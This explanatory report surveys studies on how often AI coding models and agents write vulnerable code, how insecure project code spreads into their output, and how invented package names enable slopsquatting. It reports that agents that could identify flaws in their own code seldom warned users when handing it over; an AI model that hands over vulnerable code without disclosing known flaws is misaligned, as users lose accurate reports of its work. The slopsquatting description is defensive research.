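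Six leading models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, passed both kinds of test on only 25.1% of the tasks. Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and was also evaluated on them. It finished third, so neither connection seems to have helped it much.

In one task, all six models' programs passed the functional tests, but two were vulnerable to command injection. The agent had to rebuild a service that attaches storage by running a system command with stored settings. Four models passed the settings to the command as a list. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined them into one line of text for the shell to interpret, so anyone who could edit a setting could add their own command.

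The models did best on memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, where 34.3% of attempts both worked and were secure. For flaws that reveal data to the wrong person, 0.7% did. Wu and colleagues explain that a bounds check is part of writing a line of code well, but the task description doesn't say who may see which data. In one task, all six models wrote a function that would read any file on the server, because no instruction limited it to one folder. A human programmer new to the project would lack the same information, so a low score here partly reflects how well a model guesses unstated rules.

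The researchers also examined 20 failed attempts by each model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw. This is expected when training data contains outdated, vulnerable versions of files. Memorization can't explain all the failures, though. The Java tasks came from company code that the models had probably never seen, and only 17.8% of attempts at them passed both tests, compared with 21.3% overall.

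### Two ways to read the same result

Claude Fable 5 attempted 450 tasks and wrote working programs for 410, of which 297 (72.4%) were vulnerable. The other 113 were secure, which gives a joint score of 25.1%, the share of all tasks on which one attempt passes both the functional and the security tests. Subtracting the joint score from 100% gives about 75%, slightly more than 72.4%, because that figure also includes the 40 programs that did not work.

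| Model | Tasks with working code | Joint score | Vulnerable share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 75.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a lower joint score than GLM-5.3 only because it finished fewer tasks; its working code was no less secure. Kimi-K3 finished the most tasks but had the lowest joint score, because more of its working programs were vulnerable. The last column is the better guide to risk for someone who accepts any program that passes its ordinary tests.

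A security score alone would also be misleading. A program that does nothing is hard to attack, so a model could look safe by failing to write what the user asked for.

### What security companies report

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found that models introduced a vulnerability in about 44% of tasks. Veracode sells code scanning, so it benefits from alarming results, and it uses its own scanner to decide which programs are insecure. In its tests, described in the *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), models complete 80 short functions from comments, five for each combination of four languages and four weaknesses. Each function can be written securely or insecurely. Among the 11 models added for the 2026 report, GPT-5.5 did best, with 68% of its answers secure, and six others scored between 50% and 53%.

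Results for individual weaknesses differed widely from the average. Models avoided weak cryptography 87% of the time and SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes a database query, 83% of the time. They avoided cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another person's browser, only 15% of the time, and log injection, which lets an attacker forge log entries, only 12%. Veracode would have reported that about 15% of answers were insecure if it had tested only the first two weaknesses, and more than 85% if it had tested only the last two.

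*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) found vulnerabilities in 55.8% of 3,500 programs that seven models wrote in response to 500 security-sensitive prompts. The rates for individual models ranged from 48.4% to 62.4%, and the models included older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Blain and Noiseux have a commercial interest because they founded the company that makes the tool they used.

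The tool first looks for suspicious patterns, then uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a formula, to search for an input that triggers the flaw. For example, a program might reserve memory for a list of numbers that take four bytes each. If it calculates the total with 32-bit arithmetic, a list of 1,073,741,825 numbers exceeds the 32-bit limit and the total wraps around to 4. The program then reserves four bytes and writes far beyond them. The solver found a triggering input for 1,055 flaws, equivalent to about 30% of the programs. The rest of the 55.8% depends on pattern matching alone.

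These proofs are stronger evidence than a scanner's warning, but they depend on their assumptions. Most current computers calculate memory sizes with 64 bits, so this input would not make the calculation wrap around, and the solver does not check whether an attacker could supply it. Blain and Noiseux tried to trigger seven of their findings in practice and succeeded with six.

In a smaller sample, six common scanners together missed 88 of 90 proven flaws. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the scanners cannot detect this class of flaw. Alternatively, many of the flaws may matter only under conditions the scanners are designed not to assume.

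### Code that people published

All of these tests use tasks in which a security mistake is likely. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, looked instead at files that developers had put on GitHub with a comment crediting an AI tool, which was ChatGPT in more than 90% of cases. They collected the files in February 2024 and used CodeQL to scan 7,117 of them, written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The scan found a weakness in 861 files, or 12.1%. The rate was 16.2% for ChatGPT's Python files and 2.5% for its TypeScript files.

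Pearce and colleagues also relied mainly on CodeQL. They checked each program for only one weakness and found it in 40% of programs. Schreiber and Tippe checked for every weakness CodeQL covers, more than a hundred per language, but found at least one in 12.1% of files. The choice of task probably explains most of that difference, since many published files do things that carry little security risk. Some developers will also have fixed or discarded bad suggestions before publishing.

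The 12.1% is a rough figure. Beginners may be more likely than professionals to credit ChatGPT in a comment. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment as generated code, though a person may have written some of it, and the first weakness typically came 43 lines below the comment. CodeQL also misses flaws that appear only when a program runs. The files date from 2023 or early 2024 at the latest, so they are weak evidence about today's models.

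### Why the figures range from 4% to 82%

Generated code is vulnerable much less often in short tasks than in whole projects. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on CWEval, a set of 119 tasks whose solutions average about ten lines. Of its programs, 84.7% worked and 81.2% were both working and secure, so about 4% of the working programs were vulnerable, compared with an average of 29.2% for four smaller open models.

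| Study | What the models wrote | How the researchers judged it | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Mamun and Uddin | 119 short functions | Functional and security tests | 4% of working programs (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| Schreiber and Tippe | Files that people published | CodeQL | 12.1% of files |
| Pearce and colleagues | Completions of 89 risky programs | CodeQL and manual checks | About 40% of programs |
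| Veracode | 80 short functions | Veracode's scanner | 44% of answers |
| Blain and Noiseux | Programs for 500 risky prompts | Pattern matching and a solver | 55.8% of programs |
| Wu and colleagues | 450 parts of real projects | Attacks on the running program | 72% to 82% of working programs |

Wu and colleagues chose their public cases partly for difficulty, favoring large projects and flaws whose fixes changed many files. CWEval is also an older public benchmark, so newer models may have been trained on its tasks.

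The measured rate of vulnerable code also depends on how the code is judged. A static scanner reads code without running it, so it can flag harmless code and miss real flaws. A successful attack on a running program proves that a flaw exists, but failed attacks don't rule out flaws that no one tested for. For example, a program that passes Wu and colleagues' security tests lacks one known flaw but may have others.

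Some studies use methods that nearly determine their results. For *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) had three chatbots write nine office scripts, then asked Claude Code to find up to five security problems in each. It reported 45, the maximum. The finding that every script was vulnerable may therefore reflect how Claude Code responded to the request as much as the security of the scripts. The reported problems included unused code and a missing time limit on web requests.

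The number of attempts also changes the score. A model that solves a task securely in one of five attempts scores 20% on that task if each attempt counts separately, but 100% if one success is enough. In Al Mamun and Uddin's test, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 53.6% on single attempts and 75.6% when one success in five attempts was enough. The lower figure applies to someone who uses the first answer, and someone who asks for five still has to work out which one is secure.

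Prompts that mention security usually give better results, but the gain varies a lot. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol's joint score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose only from 18.0% to 19.1%. The older models in Blain and Noiseux's study improved by about four percentage points. Insecure code already in a project can also make the code that agents add less secure, according to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026).

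None of these studies had people write the same programs under the same conditions, so none shows whether models are worse than human programmers. Tests made from old vulnerabilities can't provide a fair comparison because researchers chose tasks that a person had got wrong, so the original programmers would score zero on the security tests.

Experiments with programmers have not settled whether AI assistants make code more vulnerable. Schreiber and Tippe cite one in which people using Codex wrote more vulnerable code and felt more confident about it. They also cite an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant did better. Blain and Noiseux, however, cite the Sandoval experiment as evidence that accepting suggestions without review made code worse.

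### Do newer models write safer code?

Veracode has repeated the same test since 2023. The share of answers with correct syntax has risen from about 50% to more than 95%, but the share without a detected vulnerability stayed between 45% and 55%, and it was 56% in the 2026 report. This is an average over many models, so it could hide progress by the best ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, reached 70% to 72%. GPT-5.5, the best of the newest group, scored slightly lower.

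A newer model can also do worse than the one it replaces. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, gave four Claude models the same 26 prompts 20 times each and checked the first drafts with two scanners. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a clean draft 46.9% of the time, and its successor, Sonnet 5, did so 34.8% of the time. This is limited evidence about the models in general, because the study used few prompts and counted warnings rather than successful attacks.

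Tests that attack running programs suggest some improvement, though the latest sample is too small to establish a trend. *BaxBench*, which tests the server side of web applications, found in 2025 that attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) used 28 of its scenarios and counted 17 of 26 working programs (65%) as secure.

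The clearest improvement is on SusVibes, a set of 186 features that human programmers once implemented insecurely. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4, in the open-source harness SWE-agent, produced working code on 57% of the tasks and working, secure code on 11.8%. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* repeats the test on newer agents. Its run of the same model and harness gave 55.3% and 7.8%, so differences of a few points between runs may mean little. GPT-5.5 in the Cursor editor reached 84.9% and 24.0%, a much larger change.

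Part of that gain comes from finishing more tasks, but the secure share of working programs also doubled, from 14% to 28%. That still leaves 72% vulnerable, close to Wu and colleagues' figure for the best models. Results also depend on the harness. In Codex, OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5.5 produced working code on only 62.6% of the tasks and had a slightly lower joint score of 22.4%, but 36% of its working programs were secure.

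## Does insecure existing code make generated code insecure?

A vulnerability rate does not show where the flaws came from. A model may have learned a flaw in training or copied it from the project it is editing, or it may be able to avoid the flaw but leave out a check because the user did not mention security. More than one of these causes can apply to the same flaw.

Many tests deliberately leave security out of the request. *SecureForge* (2026), for example, has a model delete any mention of a vulnerability from each scenario, leaving only the coding task. Researchers can test the effect of this omission by adding a sentence about security and running the task again. Asking for secure code helps, but GPT-5.6-Sol still failed more than half of Wu and colleagues' tasks when they asked for it, so the omission doesn't explain most of its failures.

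### The same task in a secure and an insecure project

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, a 2026 paper from ETH Zurich, tests the effect of existing code directly. The researchers gave agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in how secure the related code was. They scored each agent by the share of its attempts that worked and contained none of the flaws they tested for, much like the joint score in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. They say vulnerabilities propagate if the score is lower with insecure related code than with secure related code, or than with no related code. The context gap is the score with secure code minus the score with insecure code.

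The first experiment had 96 tasks, covering 24 small web applications, each to be built in four frameworks. The agent had to write the server side of an application, such as a quiz builder or an invoicing tool, from a description. The project also held up to five finished applications that the agent could read but did not need. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each finished application by adding or removing fixes, and confirmed that both versions worked. They then attacked the agent's application to look for seven classes of weakness, including SQL injection.

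| Agent | Insecure neighbors compared with none | Secure neighbors compared with none | Context gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

All figures are percentage points, and a few are differences between published averages. Each agent made 288 attempts in each condition, so a drop of 3.4 points is about ten attempts, and chance alone could move one agent's score that far. Three other results make chance a less likely explanation. When the researchers told agents to follow the project's style, both the harm from insecure neighbors and the benefit from secure ones grew as the number of neighbors rose from one to five. The effect became small and inconsistent when the neighbors' weaknesses could not occur in the new application. When the neighbors were insecure in only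 one class of weakness, the new code showed little change in the other classes.

The second experiment used real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers started with a public collection of 1,507 known memory errors. In 804 cases the repair changed a single function, and in 253 of those the project contained similar code elsewhere. The researchers reviewed about 50 of the 253 by hand and kept 20. For each of these, they cut out the code around the flaw and asked the agent to fill the gap from a description that did not mention the danger. They made two versions of the project, one where the similar code was secure and one where it was insecure. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original flaw did not crash it.

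All five agents did worse when the surrounding code was insecure, by 25 to 49 percentage points and by 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, succeeding in 91% of attempts with secure surrounding code and 42% with insecure code. In one task from OpenSC, a smart card package, it read the same neighboring file in the secure and insecure versions, and it included a length check only when that file had one.

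### Why this supports a causal claim

A survey of real projects could not show that insecure code leads to more insecure code, because projects with many flaws may also have harder tasks, older code or less careful developers. In these experiments, the researchers changed the related code themselves and kept the task, wording, agent and security test the same. For the C and C++ projects, they also ran the input that triggers the flaw on the original flawed code and on the official repair, in both versions of the related code. The flaw appeared only with the original flawed code each time, so their edits had neither removed the flaw nor added another way to trigger it.

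Agents may have seen these public projects in training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original source code in half of its attempts and failed only because the test environment had no network access. Any memorized code is the same for both versions, so memorization may have changed the scores but cannot by itself explain the gap between the two versions' scores.

The 3.4-point backend difference compares insecure neighboring code with no neighboring code, while the 35.4-point C and C++ difference compares insecure code with secure code. The backend figure comparable to 35.4 is 7.8. The C and C++ experiment had no version without related code, because the missing function cannot be separated from its project, so it does not show how much of the 35.4 points is harm from insecure code and how much is help from secure code.

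The gap between 7.8 and 35.4 points is still large. The researchers suggest that agents had to use the surrounding code to fill a gap in a real project, whereas they could ignore the neighboring applications. The choice of tasks probably matters too. The C and C++ tasks come only from places where the project contains code closely similar to the missing code, and the test checks for one flaw that the similar code either guards against or does not. A new web application has to pass many functional tests and withstand several attacks, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to its neighbors. The 35.4 points are therefore an estimate for code with a close precedent in the project, and would be too high for an average edit.

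### Instructions, and what the agents said afterwards

Adding a sentence to the request that told agents to follow the project's structure and style widened the C and C++ gap to between 39 and 55 points. In the backend tasks, it doubled GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighboring code, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. Developers often give this instruction, and for good reasons.

Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code, or reminding them to follow security best practices, narrowed the gap between secure and insecure C and C++ projects to between 11 and 32 percentage points. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every attempt in the secure projects but in only 68% in the insecure ones. In the backend tasks, secure neighboring code helped less when agents got the warning than when they were told to follow the project's style. The warning seems to make agents rely less on all existing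 code, without helping them tell good examples from bad. The reminder greatly improved backend applications that agents wrote with no neighboring code, so some flaws do come from requests that leave out security.

The researchers then asked three agents two questions about the vulnerable C and C++ code the agents had just written, each in a separate copy of the conversation so that neither answer could influence the other. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another part of the project with a similar flaw.

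These percentages come from at most 60 attempts per agent. The explanations are also weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model may make up a plausible reason for its choice afterwards. The first answer shows that the agents often knew enough to avoid the flaw, but they seldom used that knowledge without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the flaw in 11.8% of the messages in which it handed over vulnerable code, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%. The other three agents never did.

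### A study that found almost no effect

*SoK* (2025), a survey of AI coding tools that includes new experiments, reached a different result. It showed six models either the vulnerable or the repaired version of 200 C and C++ functions and asked for a new function in the same style. Seeing the vulnerable version raised the rate of flaws by only 1.0% to 5.5%, which was not statistically significant.

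The request probably explains part of the difference. It was for a solution to a different problem in a different domain, where the old flaw might not apply, and the ETH Zurich team also found little effect from flaws that did not apply. But other versions of the request, including one to copy the pattern, gave similar results. The test was also too small to detect a modest effect. With 200 functions in each group and about 45% of the output vulnerable, chance alone can produce a difference of around five points. The results therefore cannot rule out an effect as small as the one in the backend tasks, but they conflict with an effect as large as 35 points from a single example in a prompt.

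### How one flaw could multiply

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a project has one function that reads uploaded files, and agents add 20 similar functions over time. Each time, the agent follows one existing function chosen at random, and nobody reviews or repairs the results. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores supply the rates, with every failed attempt counted as a flaw. A new function is then flawed 9% of the time if the agent follows a sound one and 58% of the time if it follows a flawed one. If a share x of the existing functions is flawed, the chance that the next one is flawed is

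0.09 + 0.49x

On average, about 2.8 of the 20 new functions will be flawed if the first was sound, and about 6.8 if it was flawed. The original flaw leads to about four more, and fixing it later does not fix those.

Under these assumptions, the flawed share moves toward 0.09 / (1 − 0.49), or about 18%, however the project began, because agents following a flawed function still often write a sound one. If agents instead followed whichever pattern was most common, a project that started badly could stay near 58%. The ETH Zurich team warns that successive additions could steadily weaken a project, but it tested only single additions.

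### Does flawed training data have the same effect?

The equivalent experiment for training data would be to train the same model twice, once on filtered code and once on unfiltered code. The published attempts use small models and mostly change only the fine-tuning. Jahanshahi and Mockus found known vulnerabilities in The Stack v2, but they acknowledge that they assumed an effect on model output and did not test for one.

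Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments in *Quality In, Quality Out*. They collected 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2, and scanned them with Semgrep, a tool that looks for known bad patterns. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the full set, and another on the same set after removing the flagged functions and those with syntax errors. They then had both copies generate code for the same 551,641 functions.

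The share of functions with a flagged problem fell from 5.85% to 2.16%, and the two models did about equally well on a standard test of whether code works. Most of the problems concerned maintenance and good practice, not security. Multiplying the totals by the published shares gives about 5,000 security problems from the first model and 2,800 from the second. That is a 45% fall, compared with 69% for problems of all kinds. In one example, the first model used MD5, a weak way to fingerprint data, and the second used the stronger SHA-256. Functions with security problems made up only about 1% of the training set, so a small amount of filtering had a noticeable effect.

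The improvement may look larger than it is, because Semgrep both filtered the training data and checked the output. Any flaw it cannot detect would have stayed in the training data and gone uncounted in the results. Both copies also started from a model already trained on two trillion tokens, which produced about 5,100 security problems before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unfiltered code hardly changed that number, which suggests that the model already had much of its tendency to write insecure code.

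Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran a smaller version of the experiment, fine-tuning one model on 113,811 Python functions and another on the 106,846 that passed a security scanner. They gave each model the same five requests, and the answers differed in security on only one, a database lookup. The model trained on filtered code kept the user's input separate from the query, while the other inserted it directly, which allowed SQL injection. Neither answer would run without corrections, and most of the other answers were too broken to judge. Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak.

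Other fine-tuning results are mixed. *Quality In, Quality Out* cites an experiment in which models wrote more vulnerable code as the number of vulnerable training examples rose, but the experiment's training sets had fewer than 700 functions. In *Poison with Style* (2026), fine-tuning on vulnerable public code did not significantly increase command injection, cross-site scripting or SQL injection. *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation* (2024) reports training on code from real security fixes. For one model, CodeGen2, the share of generated code that was secure rose from 56% to 58.8% in C and did not improve in C++.

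A change in the code a model writes after fine-tuning does not prove that the code in the training data caused it. *SoK* reports that fine-tuning two models on ordinary internet comments, which contained no code, increased vulnerabilities by 16% in relative terms, and by 34% when the comments were toxic. A fair test therefore needs a comparison model trained on similar but cleaner code, as in the experiments by Improta and colleagues and by Xia and Alalfi.

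### Matching flaws to their sources

Other studies look for known bugs in model-written code. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, found that Codex reproduced known one-line bugs word for word up to twice as often as the known correct versions. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on code where programmers had once made mistakes. On average, the models wrote about 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones, and 44.44% of the bugs were identical to the historical ones. Both studies cover bugs in general, most of which are not security flaws. A model that repeats a historical bug may have memorized it, or it may have made the same natural mistake as the original programmer, given the same surrounding code.

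Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced one insecure way of writing a small file server in JavaScript. It appeared around 2010 and spread through tutorials and question-and-answer sites, where developers who raised concerns got little support from other users. Browsers clean up the malicious addresses before sending them, so a developer who tests the server in a browser sees nothing wrong. The researchers confirmed the flaw in 1,756 public projects by attacking copies of them. Even when asked for secure code, popular chatbots wrote the flawed version in 56 of 80 answers. This fits the idea that models learn common flaws from public code, but the researchers could not inspect the chatbots' training data.

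Blain and Noiseux draw a similar inference from C programs that allocate memory without checking for overflow. Public C code usually lacks the check, and asking models to include it made no measurable difference. This is consistent with models having learned to omit the check in training, though Blain and Noiseux did not examine any training data either.

A direct test would be to search the training corpus for the code behind each flawed answer. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a tool that finds the most similar snippets in a corpus, along with their authors. This test requires access to the training corpus, which rules out most commercial models. Even if the tool finds a match, only retraining the model without that snippet would show that it caused the flaw, as with suspected poisoning.

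## How often do models invent package names, and have attackers used them?

When a model invents a package name, an attacker can exploit the mistake by registering that name before somebody installs it. The attack doesn't depend on the model copying a flaw from an existing project. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often models invent package names, but they know much less about the attackers.

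### How a guess becomes an install command

A code model working from memory writes a package's name by predicting the next token. For a common task, the name of a popular package such as pandas is by far the most likely continuation. For an unusual task, the model may have seen the right name only a few times, or never. It will usually write a name anyway, and package names are easy to imitate because many follow the same patterns, such as joining an abbreviation for the language to a word for the task.

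Some invented package names are based on the user's request. Li and Gao found that 5% to 11% of the names their models invented repeated a word from the user's question, and that more than half were close in meaning to one of its words. Other invented names come from another programming language. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) found that 8.7% of the Python packages its models invented were real JavaScript packages.

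Models also confuse packages with modules. A module is code that a program loads with an import statement, and its name can differ from the name of the package that contains it. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) gives the example of opencv-python, an image-processing package that programs load with `import cv2`. A model trained on thousands of copies of that line can easily write `cv2` where the package name, opencv-python, belongs.

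An import statement does not download anything. If the package is missing, the program stops with an error and the user has to work out what to install. Many users will ask the model and run the install command it suggests. A coding agent can read the error, guess the package name and run the command itself.

Spracklen and colleagues also tested whether invented names come from unlucky random choices. Models pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Lower temperatures produced fewer invented names, but preventing the models from choosing unlikely tokens did not, so an invented name is often the model's first choice. Yet when the researchers asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages, three were right more than 75% of the time, even about names they had invented themselves. Similarly, agents could often recognize their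 own vulnerable code.

The security researcher Bar Lanyado described the danger in 2023, but the attack had no common name until April 2025. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, recalls discussing with Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation how registries' logs of requests for nonexistent packages could show which invented names would be most valuable to an attacker. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested "slopsquatting", and Nesbitt posted the word on Mastodon. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) also credits Larson with coining the term and Nesbitt with spreading it.

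### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues presented their study at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, but used models from 2023 and early 2024. They tested 16 models, 14 in both Python and JavaScript and two in Python only. Half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions. A language model wrote the other half from descriptions of the most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm. Each model received 19,200 prompts per language, which produced 576,000 code samples in total.

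The researchers then determined which packages each sample needed. They collected install commands, which appeared in about 7% of the output. They also gave each model its own code and asked which packages the code required, and separately asked which packages would help with the original task. They did not use import statements, because these name modules rather than packages. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from lists of all PyPI and npm packages dated 10 January 2024.

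The models named packages 2.23 million times. In 440,445 cases (19.7%), the package did not exist. These cases included 205,474 distinct invented names. On average, the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the 13 open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59% in Python, while the smallest CodeLlama model reached 26.1% in Python and 35.7% in JavaScript. The overall rate of 19.7% is closer to the open models' average because they accounted for 24 of the 30 tests.

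The researchers describe their rates as a lower bound because they would have counted an invented name as a real package if an attacker had already registered it.

An attacker gains little from an invented name that a model never repeats. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%. An attacker can therefore ask a model the same questions repeatedly to find the names it invents consistently.

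The 43% repeat rate may be too high for ordinary chats. In the main experiment, the researchers asked for lists of packages at a temperature of 0.01, so that a model would give nearly the same answer each time. Chat assistants usually run at 0.7 to 1, so if the repeat test also used 0.01, their users would see the same name less often.

Most invented names were not near-misspellings of real ones. Spracklen and colleagues measured the Levenshtein distance from each of 76,489 invented Python names to the nearest real package name. Only 13.4% were one or two single-character changes away, 37.9% were three to five, and 48.6% were six or more. Nesbitt writes that 38% of invented names resembled real ones, which appears to be the middle group. However, Spracklen and colleagues say that even those names differ significantly from real ones. A typosquatting filter would therefore miss most slopsquatted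 packages.

Almost none of the invented names came from packages that had since been deleted, although the researchers had expected many to. They identified 12,871 packages that were on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but gone by January 2024. Only 133 of these, equal to 0.17% of the invented names, appeared among the names the models invented. All 16 models also invented more Python packages, about 10% more on average, when a question or package had become popular within the past year.

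### The same prompts in 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In the fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, Churilov checked every suspicious name against the live registries. A name counted as missing only if two different methods failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer, so names registered after the answer still counted as invented.

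| Model | Invented mentions | Share of all package mentions | Share of answers with an invented name | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,098 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,407 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,625 | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,251 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
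| GPT-5.4-mini | 982 | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 39,969 answers, which mentioned packages about 30,250 times. Of those mentions, 1,098 (3.63%) were invented names, spread over roughly 935 answers (2.34% of all answers). The rate per answer is lower mainly because many answers mention no package at all. The rate per mention is more useful for checking a list of dependencies, and the rate per answer is more useful for estimating how often a coding question produces an invented name.

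GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented package names per mention but the lowest per answer, because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, so it might do better at its normal setting.

DeepSeek V3.2 was the only open model in the test, and its rate was close to those of the commercial models. Churilov concludes that the gap between leading open and commercial models has disappeared, but does not extend this to smaller models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including small ones, and found an average rate of 24.7% in Python. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters named 100,896 packages, and 48,330 of them did not exist.

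### Corrections to the 2026 figures

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, about a quarter higher than the current ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, corrections reduced the count of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the mentions removed, 189 were import statements that correctly named a module of a real package, but the first count had treated every module name as a package name. Another 51 named packages that existed at the time but were missing from the older lists Churilov had used. A further 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, such as text containing a space. Churilov could not establish the status of 11 others, and the last was a spelling variant.

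The corrections miss some of these errors. Churilov recognized module names using a list of about 1,157 common ones, so a correct import of a rarer module still counts as invented. Names that appeared in at least one install command stayed in the count even if they were on the list, because an install command fetches whatever package has exactly that name.

Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements in the code, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models to list packages. Both studies report invented names as a share of all names, but this difference in sources probably affects the comparison with 2024. Churilov's rate of 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 2024 rate of 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo therefore do not show that the two models are equally reliable.

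Uncorrected import names may also help explain why Python now has a higher rate of invented packages than JavaScript. The commercial models of 2024 invented about 4.5% of their Python packages and 6.0% of their JavaScript packages on average, while the five models of 2026 averaged about 5.3% and 2.4%. Uncorrected import names would raise the Python rate more because Python modules often have different names from their packages, while JavaScript programs usually load a package by its own name. Churilov points out that Python's rate stayed higher after the correction and suggests that its less uniform naming habits make wrong guesses easier.

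Two other features of the test could make the rates too low. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. Churilov's program also recognized only the first package in each `pip install` command and skipped other ways of listing dependencies. The rates could be too high for coding agents, because many of them can search the web or a registry and the tested models could not. All the major developers have released stronger models since April.

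Neither study measures a related mistake, naming a package that exists but is not the one the user needs. For *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that an August 2026 paper gave as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. Someone who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs tabula-py. Installing the wrong one may be harmless, but it still gives an unrelated publisher the chance to run code.

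### Why some studies report much higher rates

Published rates vary partly because requests are worded differently. Li and Gao asked GPT-4o mini the same programming questions in several ways. When they only asked the question, 8.36% of the Python packages it mentioned did not exist. When they told it to provide a package, the rate rose to 37.09%. A model told to provide a package will name one even if the best answer uses none.

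Raj and Sahu tested code models that run on a user's own computer. The models invented packages in 0% to 10% of cases on routine tasks and in 40% to 73% of cases on prompts designed to make them do so. The routine rates are nearer to what a user would experience, since the higher rates reflect what an attacker can extract from a model.

The rate of invented names also depends on the programming language. A full PHP package name consists of a publisher and a package, and models often gave only half of it. Mainly for this reason, one small Llama model in Li and Gao's study reached a rate of 74.4% in PHP, while the average was below 10% in Python and JavaScript.

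The measured rate of invented package names can change by several points depending on what counts as invented. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reports an average of 24.7%, which would have been 32.3% if modules that come with Python and need no installation had been counted as invented.

### Do different models invent the same names?

An attacker who registers a name that only one model invents can reach only that model's users. In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one model, even though several of the models belonged to the same family. Churilov found much more overlap, with all five models inventing the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript.

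These 104 names are only 4.6% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. Each appeared 26 times on average, compared with fewer than two for the rest. More than half of the 104 are one character away from a real package, so an attacker could have thought of many of them without using a model.

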